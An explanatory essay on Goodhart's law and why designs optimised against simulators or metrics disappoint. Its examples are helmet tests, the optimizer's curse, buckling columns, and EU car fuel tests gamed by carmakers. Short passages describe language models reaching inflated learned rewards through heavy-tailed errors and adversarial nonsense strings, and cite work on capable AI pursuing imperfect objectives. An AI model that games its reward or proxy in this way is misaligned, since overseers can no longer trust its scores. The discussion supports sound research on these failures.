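# How designs optimised against a simulator or metric fail in reality, and what guards against it

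## What it means to optimise a design against a proxy

Optimising a design against a proxy means searching for the design that scores best on a measure that stands in for what the designer wants. Engineers tune wings in flow simulators, robot controllers in virtual rooms and candidate drugs against learned predictions of how they will behave, then build the design that scores best. That design usually performs worse than its score suggested, and sometimes worse than a design that took less effort to find. Economists, statisticians, roboticists and AI researchers have different names for this problem, so it helps to define the terms first using an ordinary object, a bicycle helmet.

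### A helmet and its drop test

The designer of a helmet wants cyclists who crash to suffer fewer and milder head injuries. This is the true objective, meaning what the designer wants from the finished design in use. The proxy is the score that the search maximises instead, which for helmets comes from a drop test. *Development of the STAR Evaluation System for Assessing Bicycle Helmet Protective Performance* (Bland, McNally and colleagues, 2019) describes the test in the mandatory US standard. A laboratory drops a helmeted metal headform squarely onto an anvil, and the peak linear acceleration must stay below 300 g (300 times the acceleration of gravity). The search is whatever proposes new designs and keeps the ones that score better, such as an engineer testing foam samples or a program that varies shell thickness and vents a few thousand times.

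The standard sets a pass mark, so a manufacturer may look for the lightest or cheapest helmet that passes rather than the one with the lowest reading. Either way, qualities that the test leaves out don't affect the choice of design. In BikeRadar's *Are bike helmets about to get safer*, Mazdak Ghajari, who founded a helmet laboratory at Imperial College London, says manufacturers oppose a new standard because they have spent time and money "to optimise their helmets for the current standard".

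The remaining part is the reference evaluation, a more expensive and more trusted assessment used to check the proxy. Bland and colleagues built one for bicycle helmets. Because a cyclist's head nearly always hits the road at an angle, they dropped helmets onto a 45° anvil, testing six points on the helmet at two speeds. They measured rotation as well as linear acceleration, converted the readings into a risk of concussion, and weighted each impact speed by how often it occurs in real crashes. The thirty popular models they tested were all certified under the US standard, but their scores varied more than twofold, from 10.9 to 25.3, where lower is better.

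Designers don't search on the reference evaluation directly, mostly because it is too expensive to run on every candidate. Baker, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Do Popular Bicycle Helmets Protect*, ran a similar oblique test on 30 helmets popular in the UK and needed twelve impacts on six samples for each model. Comparing a thousand shapes that way would require making and testing six thousand helmets. Counting injuries among real riders would come closer to the true objective, but it takes years and requires people to crash in the worse helmets. For a new product, there may be no injuries to count. Pan, Mason and Matar (2021), in *Data-Centric Engineering*, point out that engineers at the prototype stage have very little data because no working plant or system exists to produce it.

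So designers use simulators, which are programs or laboratory rigs, like the drop tower, that imitate the conditions of use and return a score. If a simulator is too slow to run thousands of times, they fit a fast statistical model, called a surrogate, to a sample of its results and use it to search for designs.

### Inflation, regret and over-optimisation

Suppose a program searches for helmet designs, and the proxy and true performance are both scored from 0 to 100, with higher meaning safer. The scores below are invented.

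| Design | Candidates tried when it turned up | Proxy score | True performance | Inflation | Regret if chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 60 | 58 | 2 | 12 |
| B | 200 | 75 | 70 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 5,000 | 90 | 62 | 28 | 8 |

The program returns C, which has the highest proxy score. Its inflation, the proxy score minus the true performance, is 28 points. Its regret is the true performance of the best available design minus that of the chosen one: B would have given 70 and C gives 62, so the regret is 8. Flynn (2026), in *Fidelity Regret*, writes the same quantity as a formula,

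Reg = max over d of s_ref(d) − s_ref(d_cheap),

where s_ref is the score from the reference evaluation and d_cheap is the design that the cheap simulator ranks first.

A search over-optimises when it keeps raising the proxy score after true performance has started to fall. Between B and C, the proxy score rose by 15 points while true performance fell by 8, so stopping at B would have been better. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls this pattern "Goodharting", where optimising the proxy helps at first but does harm past some threshold. How soon a search reaches the threshold depends on the optimisation pressure, which is how hard it pushes on the proxy, measured by the number of candidates tried, the training steps taken or the distance moved from ordinary designs.

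One of these quantities can be large while another is zero. If the rig read 20 points too high on every helmet but was otherwise perfect, the search would pick B, with an inflation of 20 and a regret of zero. If instead the search had gone straight from A to C without trying B, true performance would have risen from 58 to 62, so its record would show no over-optimisation, but the regret would still be 8. Inflation harms anyone who relied on the inflated score, whereas regret matters only if a better design was available. C is still a better helmet than A, so a badly inflated score doesn't prove that the search was a waste of time.

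### Goodhart's law and its four variants

This family of failures is usually called Goodhart's law, a name that comes from monetary policy. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, gave a paper on British monetary management at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, and the Reserve Bank of Australia lists that paper as the first reference to the law. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." The best-known version is later and broader: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement*, a profile of Goodhart, credits this version to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) places a rewording by Keith Hoskin between Goodhart's version and hers.

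In an encyclopedia entry that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart explains what he had noticed. Central banks had each targeted the measure of the money supply with the steadiest past relationship to national income. By 1975 many such relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. He describes his remark as a throwaway line based on limited observation. The remark gives no mechanism for the breakdown and no indication of when a proxy will remain reliable.

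Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, supply the mechanisms, and they distinguish four.

*Regressional* Goodhart needs nothing more than noise. Write the proxy as M = G + ε, where G is the goal and ε is a random error. Anyone who selects designs for high M also selects for high ε, even if the errors average out to zero. When Bland and colleagues repeated the same impact on fresh samples of the same helmet, the peak acceleration differed by 4.6% on average, so a designer who ranked helmets on one drop each would choose the winner partly for a lucky drop. (The inflation that one should expect from picking the highest of several uncertain estimates is known as the optimizer's curse.)

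*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes designs into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. The cause may be a formula too simple to work outside the range of the original data, or a real change in how things behave. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a wind gauge reads too low once the wind exceeds its tolerance, so an engineer who had learned the link between readings and storm damage in moderate winds would underestimate the damage in the strongest ones. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, likens regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate.

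In *causal* Goodhart, the designer's action breaks the relationship between the proxy and the goal. A developer might use an accurate map of wind speeds to put many windmills where the wind is strongest. The windmills then change the wind, so the map no longer describes the site.

The *adversarial* variant requires a second party with its own goals. Ghajari's laboratory buys its helmets in shops because manufacturers could modify any samples they supplied. Carmakers went further and fitted defeat devices, software that changes how an engine behaves during an emissions test.

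Manheim and Garrabrant note that the variants often occur together, and some failures are hard to classify. When a search program finds a bug in a simulator's physics, the failure fits better under extremal Goodhart, because the search has reached a region where the simulator's score no longer tracks real performance. This can look like cheating, but the program has no aim apart from the score, and nobody is working against the designer.

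### An inaccurate measure and a measure of something else

Two quite different faults can separate a proxy from the true objective, and the helmet tests contain both.

A proxy can measure the right quantity badly, in which case the remedy is a better instrument. Earlier oblique tests used the head of a standard crash-test dummy, the Hybrid III. Baker and colleagues explain that its surface has too much friction, which makes it overpredict head rotation. They used a new headform with more realistic friction, mass and moments of inertia.

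A proxy can also measure a different quantity from the one it stands for. The drop tests in current helmet standards measure linear motion, which relates to skull fracture, but not rotation, which relates to diffuse injury across the brain. A better accelerometer will not fix that. Among the 30 helmets that Baker and colleagues tested, the estimated risk from rotation was 4.21 times as high in the worst helmet as in the best, compared with 1.76 times for linear motion.

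Three of the helmet models in the same study came in versions with and without MIPS, a liner that lets the helmet slip a little relative to the head. The liner reduced rotation, made no difference to linear acceleration, and added between £15 and £25 to the price. A designer who scored only linear acceleration would see a cost and no benefit, and would leave the liner out.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the general danger that, when a proxy omits features that matter, optimisation will trade arbitrarily large losses in those features for arbitrarily small gains in the proxy. There is no sign that this has happened with helmets. Baker and colleagues cite a meta-analysis covering 64,000 cyclists in which helmets protected the head, and neither their tests nor those of Bland and colleagues show that designing helmets to meet the standard has made them worse. The tests do show room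 for regret, but that is a weaker finding than over-optimisation.

Adding a missing quantity to a test may not change designs if existing ones already meet the new limit. A draft revision of the European standard, summarised in iTeh's *Helmets for cyclists*, keeps a limit of 250 g on linear acceleration and adds a limit of 35 radians per second on rotational speed in an oblique impact at 6.5 metres per second. In Baker and colleagues' tests at the same impact speed, the peak rotational speeds of 30 helmets ranged from 8.5 to 29.9 radians per second. If the two set-ups are comparable, all 30 would already pass, and the new limit would not push their makers to reduce rotation.

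It is often hard to tell how much each fault contributes to a shortfall. Flynn, who compares simulators of genetic circuits that need little computation with ones that need a lot, warns that a gap between two simulators can combine the effect of a different objective with that of a more faithful model of the same objective.

### Exploits and ordinary errors

Every simulator has errors, and most of them do not depend on how the design was chosen. If the accelerometer on a helmet drop rig reads 5% high, it reads 5% high for every helmet, whether the designer picked it at random or spent a year optimising it.

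An exploit is a design that scores well *because of* an error or omission in the proxy. Standards tests do not strike the rim of the helmet, although Bland and colleagues note that cyclists commonly hit it. A program set to reduce weight while passing the test could thin the foam at the rim to almost nothing without lowering its score. Real helmets do not seem to have been thinned in this way, since the risk at one of the two rim sites that Bland and colleagues struck was lower than at most of the other sites. Surrogates also create exploits. Pan and colleagues warn that these fitted models make errors outside their training range and introduce false minima, points at which the surrogate predicts a good design and the slower simulator does not. An optimiser searches for minima, so it can easily settle in a false one.

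These cases can be told apart by comparing the proxy's error on the chosen design with its error on designs that nobody selected for their score. If the two are about the same, the simulator has an ordinary error. If the error on the chosen design is much larger and in that design's favour, selection caused the excess, through luck or through an exploit. Repeating the measurement distinguishes luck from an exploit, because a second drop will expose a lucky first drop, but no number of repeats will expose a bare rim.

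A simulator can agree well with reality on ordinary designs and still be unsafe to optimise against. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of risks from AI, states more generally that a positive correlation between proxy and target in some reference population does not establish that maximising one will maximise the other, so a proxy needs validation under the selection pressure it will guide. It adds that not every proxy becomes harmful under pressure. Whether one does depends on the measure and on which designs the search can reach.

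### What stands for reality

All of these checks depend on the reference evaluation, which may also be far from the true objective. Neither Baker and colleagues nor Bland and colleagues counted injured cyclists. Baker and colleagues took their curve for rotational injury from experiments on large animals, which earlier researchers had scaled to humans. Their curve for linear injury came from reconstructions of 30 collisions involving elderly road users, with an adjustment for younger people. They weighted the two risks equally because they had too little data to justify any other weighting. Bland and colleagues estimated concussion risk from the head impacts of high-school and college American football players. They offer some reassurance by citing a study in which a football helmet that performed better in the laboratory was also associated with fewer concussions on the field.

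Much of the research on proxy failure checks a simulator only against a better simulator, not against reality. Flynn's reference scores combine laboratory measurements of single genetic components into predictions for whole circuits, and he cautions that "greater fidelity does not establish ground truth". *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes a similar point about an experiment on language models by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, where the "ground truth" is a second model that stands in for human judges.

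Such studies can score every one of thousands of designs, more than any workshop could afford to build and test. They can then compute regret exactly, but only relative to the reference simulator. If the proxy and the reference leave out the same piece of physics, a design that exploits the omission will score well on both, and the inflation will stay hidden until somebody builds the design.

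## Why the best-scoring design disappoints

Even when a proxy has no exploits and no bias, the design that scores highest on it will tend to perform worse than its score, because it was picked for having the highest score. Smith and Winkler (2006) studied this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* for decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several alternatives and recommends the one with the highest estimate.

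### The optimizer's curse

Suppose design i has a true value μ_i and a score V_i = μ_i + ε_i, where the error ε_i averages out to zero. Let w be the design that wins and b the design that is truly best. Because w has the highest score, V_w ≥ V_b whatever the errors happen to be. Averaging over the errors gives

E[V_w] ≥ E[V_b] = μ_b ≥ E[μ_w].

The equality in the middle holds because nobody picked b for its score, so its error still averages zero. The first term is the chosen design's expected score and the last is its expected true performance, so the difference between them is the expected inflation. The expected regret, μ_b − E[μ_w], is part of that difference, so with unbiased scores the expected inflation is never smaller than the expected regret.

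In the simplest case, three options each have a true value of 0 and are scored with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three scores averages 0.85, so the designer should expect the chosen option to fall short of its score by 0.85 standard deviations. With 30 such options the shortfall is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The regret in both cases is zero, because any other choice would have been just as good. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes the same distinction in a 2026 blog post, also called *The optimizer's curse*, where he says that the optimizer isn't making bad decisions but the naive estimate of their value is too high.

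Inflation shrinks when one option is better than the others. Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose true values were Δ apart, measured in standard deviations of the error. Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants pointed out a mistake in the simulation that made their published figures wrong, and Smith and Winkler replaced those figures in a February 2007 correction.

| Separation Δ | Disappointment as published | Corrected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
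|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The expected disappointment is still 0.54 at a separation of 1.0, although the 2006 figures suggested that a moderate gap between the options nearly removes the problem. At a separation of 2.0, where the designer picks the right option 92% of the time, the disappointment is about four times the published value.

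In auctions, this effect is called the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is likely to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. Roboticists call a version of it simulation optimisation bias.

### A thousand candidates, with and without exploits

A design search usually tries far more than three options, and the options differ in quality. Suppose that the true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the errors independently follow the same distribution. The expected results below are calculated from these assumptions.

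| Candidates | Top score | True value of the winner | True value of the best candidate | True value of the winner if 1 design in 1,000 is an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 | −2.3 |

Setting aside the last column for now, we see that with 1,000 candidates the top score is about 4.6 and the winner's true value is about 2.3. Merit and luck contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average half of any high score is luck. Both inflation and regret grow as the search gets longer. But so does the true value of the winner, and a designer who stopped at 10 candidates to avoid disappointment would get a design less than half as good. *Constructing Goodhart*, an essay on when Goodhart's law applies, likewise concludes that a designer should keep maximising any proxy that consists of the goal plus unrelated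 noise of roughly constant size.

Now add exploits. Let each candidate have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a design with a proxy score of 10 and a true value of −5. Ordinary scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, so they almost never reach 10, and an exploit wins whenever the search finds one. The chance that it finds at least one among n candidates is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 1% for 10 candidates, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. With 1,000 candidates, the expected true value is therefore

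0.37 × 2.3 + 0.63 × (−5) ≈ −2.3.

This is over-optimisation as defined earlier. The expected true value peaks at almost 1.3 with about 45 candidates and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. With 10,000 candidates, the search is almost certain to return an exploit.

Ordinary validation would probably miss the problem. Exploits lower the correlation between score and true value only from 0.71 to 0.65, and most engineers would still call a simulator with that correlation useful. If someone built 100 randomly chosen designs to check the proxy, the sample would contain no exploit nine times out of ten.

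### What the tails of the error decide

The two examples differ in where the largest errors come from and which designs have them. Statisticians analyse this using the tails of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

A score of 4.6 in the first example could belong to a good design with a true value of 2.3 and an error of 2.3, or to an average design with a true value of 0 and an error of 4.6. The good design is about 200 times as likely when true values and errors are both normally distributed. Now suppose the errors are heavy-tailed, with a probability density that falls off only as the inverse cube of their size. A score of 20 is then more than 10²⁰ times as likely to come from an average design with an error of 20 as from a design with a true value of 10 and an error of 10, so a very high score is evidence of a very large error and almost nothing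 else.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful, and prove that the tail of the error decides between them. Their analysis assumed that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. For a normally distributed goal G and error, they find that the average true value of the designs scoring above a high threshold m is approximately

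E[G | M > m] ≈ m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

where M is the score, a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error and c is the covariance between the two. With a = b = 1 and c = 0 this gives the half from the worked example. True value keeps rising with the score, although the score becomes less and less informative among the designs at the top. In the worked example, the correlation between score and true value drops from 0.71 among all designs to about 0.24 among those that score above 4.6. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign. An engineer who finds that the scores of the finalists barely predict their performance can't conclude that the search was wasted.

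Their result requires the goal to vary more than the error. If the error varies more and is strongly negatively correlated with the goal, a + c can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, true value falls by a quarter of a point for each additional point of score, even without a heavy tail.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case with a heavy-tailed error whose largest values tend to fall on the least valuable designs. As the score threshold rises, the average true value goes to zero, the lowest value possible in their model, and it gets there faster when the error's tail is thinner. So it matters which designs get the large errors, as well as how heavy the tail is. The exploit in the table above has an error of exactly 15 and none larger, so its tail isn't heavy in the mathematical sense. It is still harmful because the error belongs to a bad design and is big enough to beat every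 ordinary score.

The number of candidates also matters more when tails are heavy. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes tails with a parameter θ, which is 2 for tails like a normal distribution's and below 1 for heavy ones. The expected largest of n independent draws grows roughly as (log n)^(1/θ). Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 triples log n, so the expected largest error grows by a factor of about 1.7 when θ is 2 and about 9 when θ is 0.5.

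Much of this recent theory concerns language models, which developers tune to raise a reward learned from human judgements. A common safeguard is to penalise the tuned model for moving away from the original, with the distance measured by the KL divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this works when the reward's error is light-tailed, and true utility can then rise without limit as developers loosen the penalty. When the error is heavy-tailed, some models can reach an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original. This is possible because the KL divergence is an average, so it barely increases when a model raises the probability of a few outputs with enormous rewards. Zhang and colleagues show that another measure, the Rényi divergence, penalises such concentrated changes more heavily and keeps the reward bounded. Sampling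 n outputs and keeping the one with the highest reward also avoids the worst of the problem, since no output can become more than n times as likely as before. These guarantees limit the proxy reward but don't ensure that the output is good, and the search that ended at −2.3 above used this kind of sampling.

It isn't clear how often real errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues tested reward models and found results consistent with light tails, and Zhang and colleagues describe common reward models as approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But they also describe attacks that search directly for strings of text fragments and find nonsense with abnormally high rewards. The errors that matter are those in the designs a search can reach, and a sample of ordinary outputs may not include the largest of them.

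### A column optimised for perfect geometry

Over-optimisation can occur without any randomness, as a small example in a discussion under *Constructing Goodhart* shows. The designer wants to maximise x + y but can only measure x, and every feasible design lies on or inside the circle x² + y² = 1. The search starts at x = 0, y = 0.8, where the true value is 0.8. Increasing x raises the true value to 1.4 at (0.6, 0.8), where the design reaches the circle. After that, x can only grow if y shrinks. The true value rises slightly to 1.41 where x and y are equal, then falls to 1.0 at the end of the search, where x = 1 and y = 0.

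The final design still beats the starting point. If the search had started on the circle at (0.6, 0.8), it would have made things worse overall. *Constructing Goodhart* argues that this is the usual case in practice, because people have already made the improvements that don't require trade-offs.

Van der Neut (1969) analysed a physical version of this problem in *The interaction of local buckling and column failure of thin-walled compression members*. The model column consists of two flat plates, called flanges, joined by webs. Under compression, it can fail by bowing sideways as a whole or by rippling locally in its thin flanges. For a fixed amount of metal, making the column wider and its flanges thinner raises the load at which it bows, P_E, and lowers the load at which the flanges ripple, P_L. A perfectly straight column carries the smaller of the two loads, so an optimiser that assumes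 perfect geometry widens the column until P_E and P_L are equal.

Real columns are slightly bent. If the initial bow is e, a load P enlarges it to e / (1 − P/P_E), and the bend shifts some of the load onto the flange on the inside of the curve. Let h be the distance between the flanges. That flange ripples when

P · [1 + (2e/h) / (1 − P/P_E)] = P_L.

At the optimiser's design, P_E = P_L, and writing p for P/P_L turns this into (1 − p)² = (2e/h) · p. In a column 100 mm deep, a bow of 2 mm gives p = 0.82, so the column loses 18% of its predicted strength. Reducing the bow to 0.5 mm only halves the loss, to just under 10%. If the designer had instead made P_E one and a half times P_L, the 2 mm bow would have reduced the strength by 9%. The two failures reinforce each other, and small imperfections weaken the column most where the two loads coincide.

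Dubina and Ungureanu (2014), who work on thin-walled steel members, use "erosion of the critical load" to mean the difference between the ideal and the actual load, which is the same thing as inflation. Thompson and Hunt optimised both van der Neut's column and a truss column, and titled one of their papers *Dangers of structural optimization*.

*Mode Interaction in Structures* (Byskov, 2004), a review of the field, accepts that imperfections may erode the optimum but adds that "the so-called naive design may still be the best." Under the simple formula above, the naive design is nearly the best. If the amount of metal is fixed and the column's width and depth change together, P_E varies with the square of the width and P_L with its inverse fourth power. With a 2 mm bow, the best column is then only about 3% narrower than the naive one, with thicker flanges, and it carries 83% of the predicted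 load instead of 82%. The naive design therefore has an inflation of 18 points and a regret of about one. Rating the column at its predicted strength would be dangerous, but an engineer who tests it and lowers the rating loses almost nothing by using the naive shape.

The formula probably exaggerates the loss, because it counts the first ripple as failure, and a flat plate can still carry load after it ripples. Some early analyses of real structures also overestimated the effect. Byskov reports that the first studies of truss columns did so because they left out the continuity of the flanges, and that a later researcher found the same kind of overestimate in an early study of stiffened panels. Van der Neut's own column can be sensitive to imperfections, indifferent to them or even insensitive, depending on the ratio of the two loads.

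The interaction between buckling modes also appears in the laboratory. In *Experiments on interactive buckling in optimized stiffened panels*, Butler, Lillico and colleagues designed aluminium panels of three shapes with a fast optimisation program based on linear buckling theory, then compressed five of them until they collapsed. All five showed significant interaction at final failure.

### Shrinking the scores

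Three general remedies don't require a better simulator: correcting the scores downwards, stopping the search early, and choosing at random among the good candidates. The table shows the expected true value of the chosen design when these remedies are applied to the worked example with 1,000 candidates available.

| Rule | No exploits | 1 exploit in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the top score | 2.3 | −2.3 |
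| Halve every score, then take the top | 2.3 | −2.3 |
| Stop after 45 candidates and take the top | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Pick at random from the top 5% | 1.5 | 1.3 |

Halving the scores is Smith and Winkler's own remedy, applied to this example. They propose that the analyst start with a prior, a distribution describing how good designs of this kind tend to be, and use Bayes' rule to combine it with each score. They describe this as "disciplined skepticism". If the prior is normal with mean μ₀ and standard deviation τ, and the score's error has standard deviation s, the corrected score is

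μ₀ + k · (V − μ₀), where k = τ² / (τ² + s²).

A precise score moves only slightly toward the mean, while a noisy one moves most of the way. In the example, τ = s = 1, so k is one half and the winner's score of 4.6 becomes 2.3, which on average equals the design's true value.

When every score is equally noisy, though, the correction adjusts them all by the same rule and leaves the ranking unchanged, so it removes the inflation but doesn't reduce the regret. It can only change the choice when some scores are noisier than others. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. The label on one box is exact and reads 50. Someone has altered the labels on the other nine by adding the roll of one 20-sided die and subtracting the roll of another, and the highest of those labels reads 60. Those nine boxes each held 45 coins, so the box marked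 50 was the best choice.

Whether the correction favours the exact box or the noisy one depends on how much the boxes really vary. The dice give an error with a standard deviation of about 8. If the prior has a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 5, the label of 60 shrinks to 49, and the exact box ranks higher. If the prior's standard deviation is 10 instead, the 60 shrinks only to 54, and the noisy box ranks higher. The formula is simple, but another reader of the essay complains that it isn't obvious what prior to use.

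Designers can estimate the prior from a long record of similar trials. Companies do this with A/B tests, the randomised experiments they use to choose which changes to a website or app to launch. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn that Bayesian corrections are sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably even more so after selection, and propose a shrinkage factor that accounts for each experiment's characteristics. In a 2026 version of the paper by Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, the method reduced bias more than existing ones did, both in simulations and on data from Meta, where they work.

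Inflation also builds up when a search repeatedly picks a winner and improves on it. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on improving prompts for language models, reports a 29.4% gain from chaining such steps but explains in its appendix that this figure is too optimistic. The noise in each measurement was larger than the estimated spread of the true effects, so k was below one half and the correction was large.

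*Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that the best correction depends on whether the decision-maker cares about estimating the winner's value or choosing the right winner.

None of this helps against an exploit unless the prior includes exploits. The normal prior reduces the exploit's score from 10 to 5, which is still the highest in the list. A designer who knew that one design in 1,000 was an exploit, and roughly what it would score, could use Bayes' rule to avoid it. An ordinary design almost never scores 10, so the designer would identify the winner as an exploit, value it at −5 and choose the next design in the list. But a designer who knew that much about the exploits could probably fix the proxy instead.

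### Stopping early

In the example with exploits, that rule gives its best expected result when the search stops after 45 candidates, but calculating that number requires knowing how common and how bad the exploits are. If they were 100 times rarer, searching all 1,000 candidates would give an expected true value of 2.2, compared with 1.6 for stopping at 45.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* gives a theory of when to stop optimising a proxy. Karwowski and colleagues study agents that learn by trial and error in small simulated worlds, and describe each way of behaving by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible behaviours then form a solid with flat faces, and a reward function is a direction in that space. Training moves the agent in the direction of the proxy reward until it hits a face, and then along that face. If the angle between the proxy and the true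 reward is less than 90°, the first stretch always increases the true reward. Each new face bends the path, and after a bend the true reward may start to fall. The circle in the previous example works the same way, with one continuous curve in place of the flat faces.

Their rule stops the search when the proxy reward the agent gains per unit of distance travelled falls below sin θ times its greatest possible rate, where θ is the largest angle the designer believes could separate the proxy from the true reward. In the circle example the true angle is 45°, and setting θ to 45° stops the search where x and y are equal, which is the best design. A cautious θ of 60° stops the search slightly early, at a true value of 1.40, while an overconfident θ of 20° lets it run too far, ending at 1.28.

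Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in grids, trees and randomly generated worlds. Without it, the true reward rose and then fell in only 19.3% of their experiments. With a correct bound on the angle, the rule prevented the fall every time, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. The researchers had not expected such a large loss, and they recommend the rule when avoiding over-optimisation is essential. If the designer's bound on the angle is too small, the result can in the worst case be as bad as with no rule.

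*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance without a mathematical description of the gap between proxy and goal. Karwowski and colleagues' angle θ is such a description, and they point out that a designer with a resource-intensive way of measuring the true reward can use it to estimate θ. A few reference evaluations could then be enough to find a safe stopping point. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) addresses the same difficulty on a larger scale, setting out conditions under which a sufficiently capable AI system that pursues a fixed, imperfect objective about outcomes will cause a catastrophe, while a system with the right amount of constraint on its capabilities produces something valuable.

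### Choosing at random among the best

Quantilisation means ranking the candidates by proxy score and picking one at random from the top fraction. If that fraction is 5%, no candidate is more than 20 times as likely to be chosen as in a random draw from all the candidates. In the worked example, 0.1% of the candidates are exploits, so the designer picks an exploit at most 2% of the time, compared with 63% when choosing the top-scoring candidate.

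This is the least demanding of the three remedies because the designer doesn't need to know what the exploits look like or how highly they score. *Embedded Agency* compares it to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe, even if nobody has checked any particular apple. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a version of this for a learning agent that picks at random among the states with high observed reward. The agent's average regret comes close to zero when only a small fraction of the states have a corrupted reward.

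Quantilisation gives a weaker design on average when the proxy is sound. Without exploits, the random pick from the top 5% has an expected true value of 1.5, about a third less than the top scorer's 2.3. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects quantilisation for AI systems because it would probably reduce performance significantly, by more than its safety benefit justifies.

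The designer does need to know that bad designs are rare among the candidates. *Embedded Agency* asks where such a trusted distribution would come from, and this is a practical problem for engineering searches. If 5% of the candidates are exploits, the top 5% may all be exploits. Many searches also don't draw their candidates independently. An evolutionary program breeds each generation from the highest scorers of the one before, so a single exploit among the first few hundred designs can fill the top 5% with its descendants some generations later, and a random pick from that group will return one of them.

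## Cars tuned to a laboratory test

The worked examples so far used invented errors, but researchers can measure real ones in European cars. Every model has an official fuel figure from a laboratory test, and owners and on-board meters have recorded how much fuel millions of these cars burn on the road.

A carmaker can sell a new model in the European Union only after it passes a type-approval test, which physically simulates driving. In a laboratory, the car's wheels turn on rollers while a driver follows a fixed trace of speed against time and instruments record fuel use and emissions. The rollers must resist the wheels as strongly as air and tarmac would, so engineers first take the car to a test track, bring it up to about 120 km/h, put it in neutral and record how quickly it slows down. From this coast-down they calculate the car's road load, the coefficients they use to set the rollers.

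The regulator wants to cut the carbon dioxide that cars emit in use, and its proxy is the grams per kilometre measured on laboratory rollers. Nearly all the carbon in fuel turns into CO2, so the same figure also measures fuel consumption. In 2009 the EU set mandatory limits on the average official CO2 emissions of each carmaker's new cars, with penalties for exceeding them. Official emissions had been falling by about 1% a year before the limits and fell by about 3% a year afterwards, according to *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019), a report from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation. Carmakers met the 2015 target two years early.

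Regulators last amended the test, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), in the 1990s and began to replace it only in 2017. Over that period, carmakers came under increasing pressure to do well on it.

### Lowering the result without saving fuel

An earlier edition of the series, ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2015), explains the difference between laboratory and road results as of 2014.

| Source of the difference | Examples | Estimated share in 2014 |
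|---|---|---|
| Coast-down on the track | Choosing and preparing the tyres, picking the track and the weather, conditioning the car beforehand | About a quarter |
| Run on the rollers | Breaking in the car, charging its battery first, using up the tolerances on instruments, special driving techniques, fitting pre-series parts | More than half |
| Technology that does better in the test | Stop-start systems, hybrid drive, automatic gearboxes, small direct-injection petrol engines | About a tenth |
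| Everything else | Air conditioning and entertainment systems that the test leaves off or only partly counts, driving style | The remainder |

If a carmaker charges the battery before the test, the engine does not have to charge it during the test, so the car uses less fuel in the test but no less on the road. More than three quarters of the difference came from steps like this in preparing and running the test. Most of them need not change the car that goes on sale, so they inflate the score without making the design worse. Choosing technology by its test results can make the design worse, because the device that saves more fuel in the test may save less on the road.

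The shares are estimates, which the analysts discussed with emissions-testing experts. Tietge and colleagues cite a later estimate that attributes more than a third of the gap to road load. Together, the 2015 estimates imply a gap of about 10% in 2002 and 35% in 2014, which closely matches what private drivers recorded. But the analysts probably knew the drivers' figures when they made the estimates, which makes the match weaker evidence. More direct evidence comes from independent organisations, which measured higher road loads than carmakers had submitted.

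### The gap under an unchanged test

Tietge and colleagues define the gap as road emissions minus official emissions, divided by official emissions. This is inflation as a percentage of the proxy score, with the sign reversed because lower emissions are better. They combined data on about 1.3 million cars from 15 sources in eight countries, including fuel cards, company fleets, magazine tests and websites where drivers log their fuel use. The average gap grew from 8% for 2001 cars to 39% for 2017 cars.

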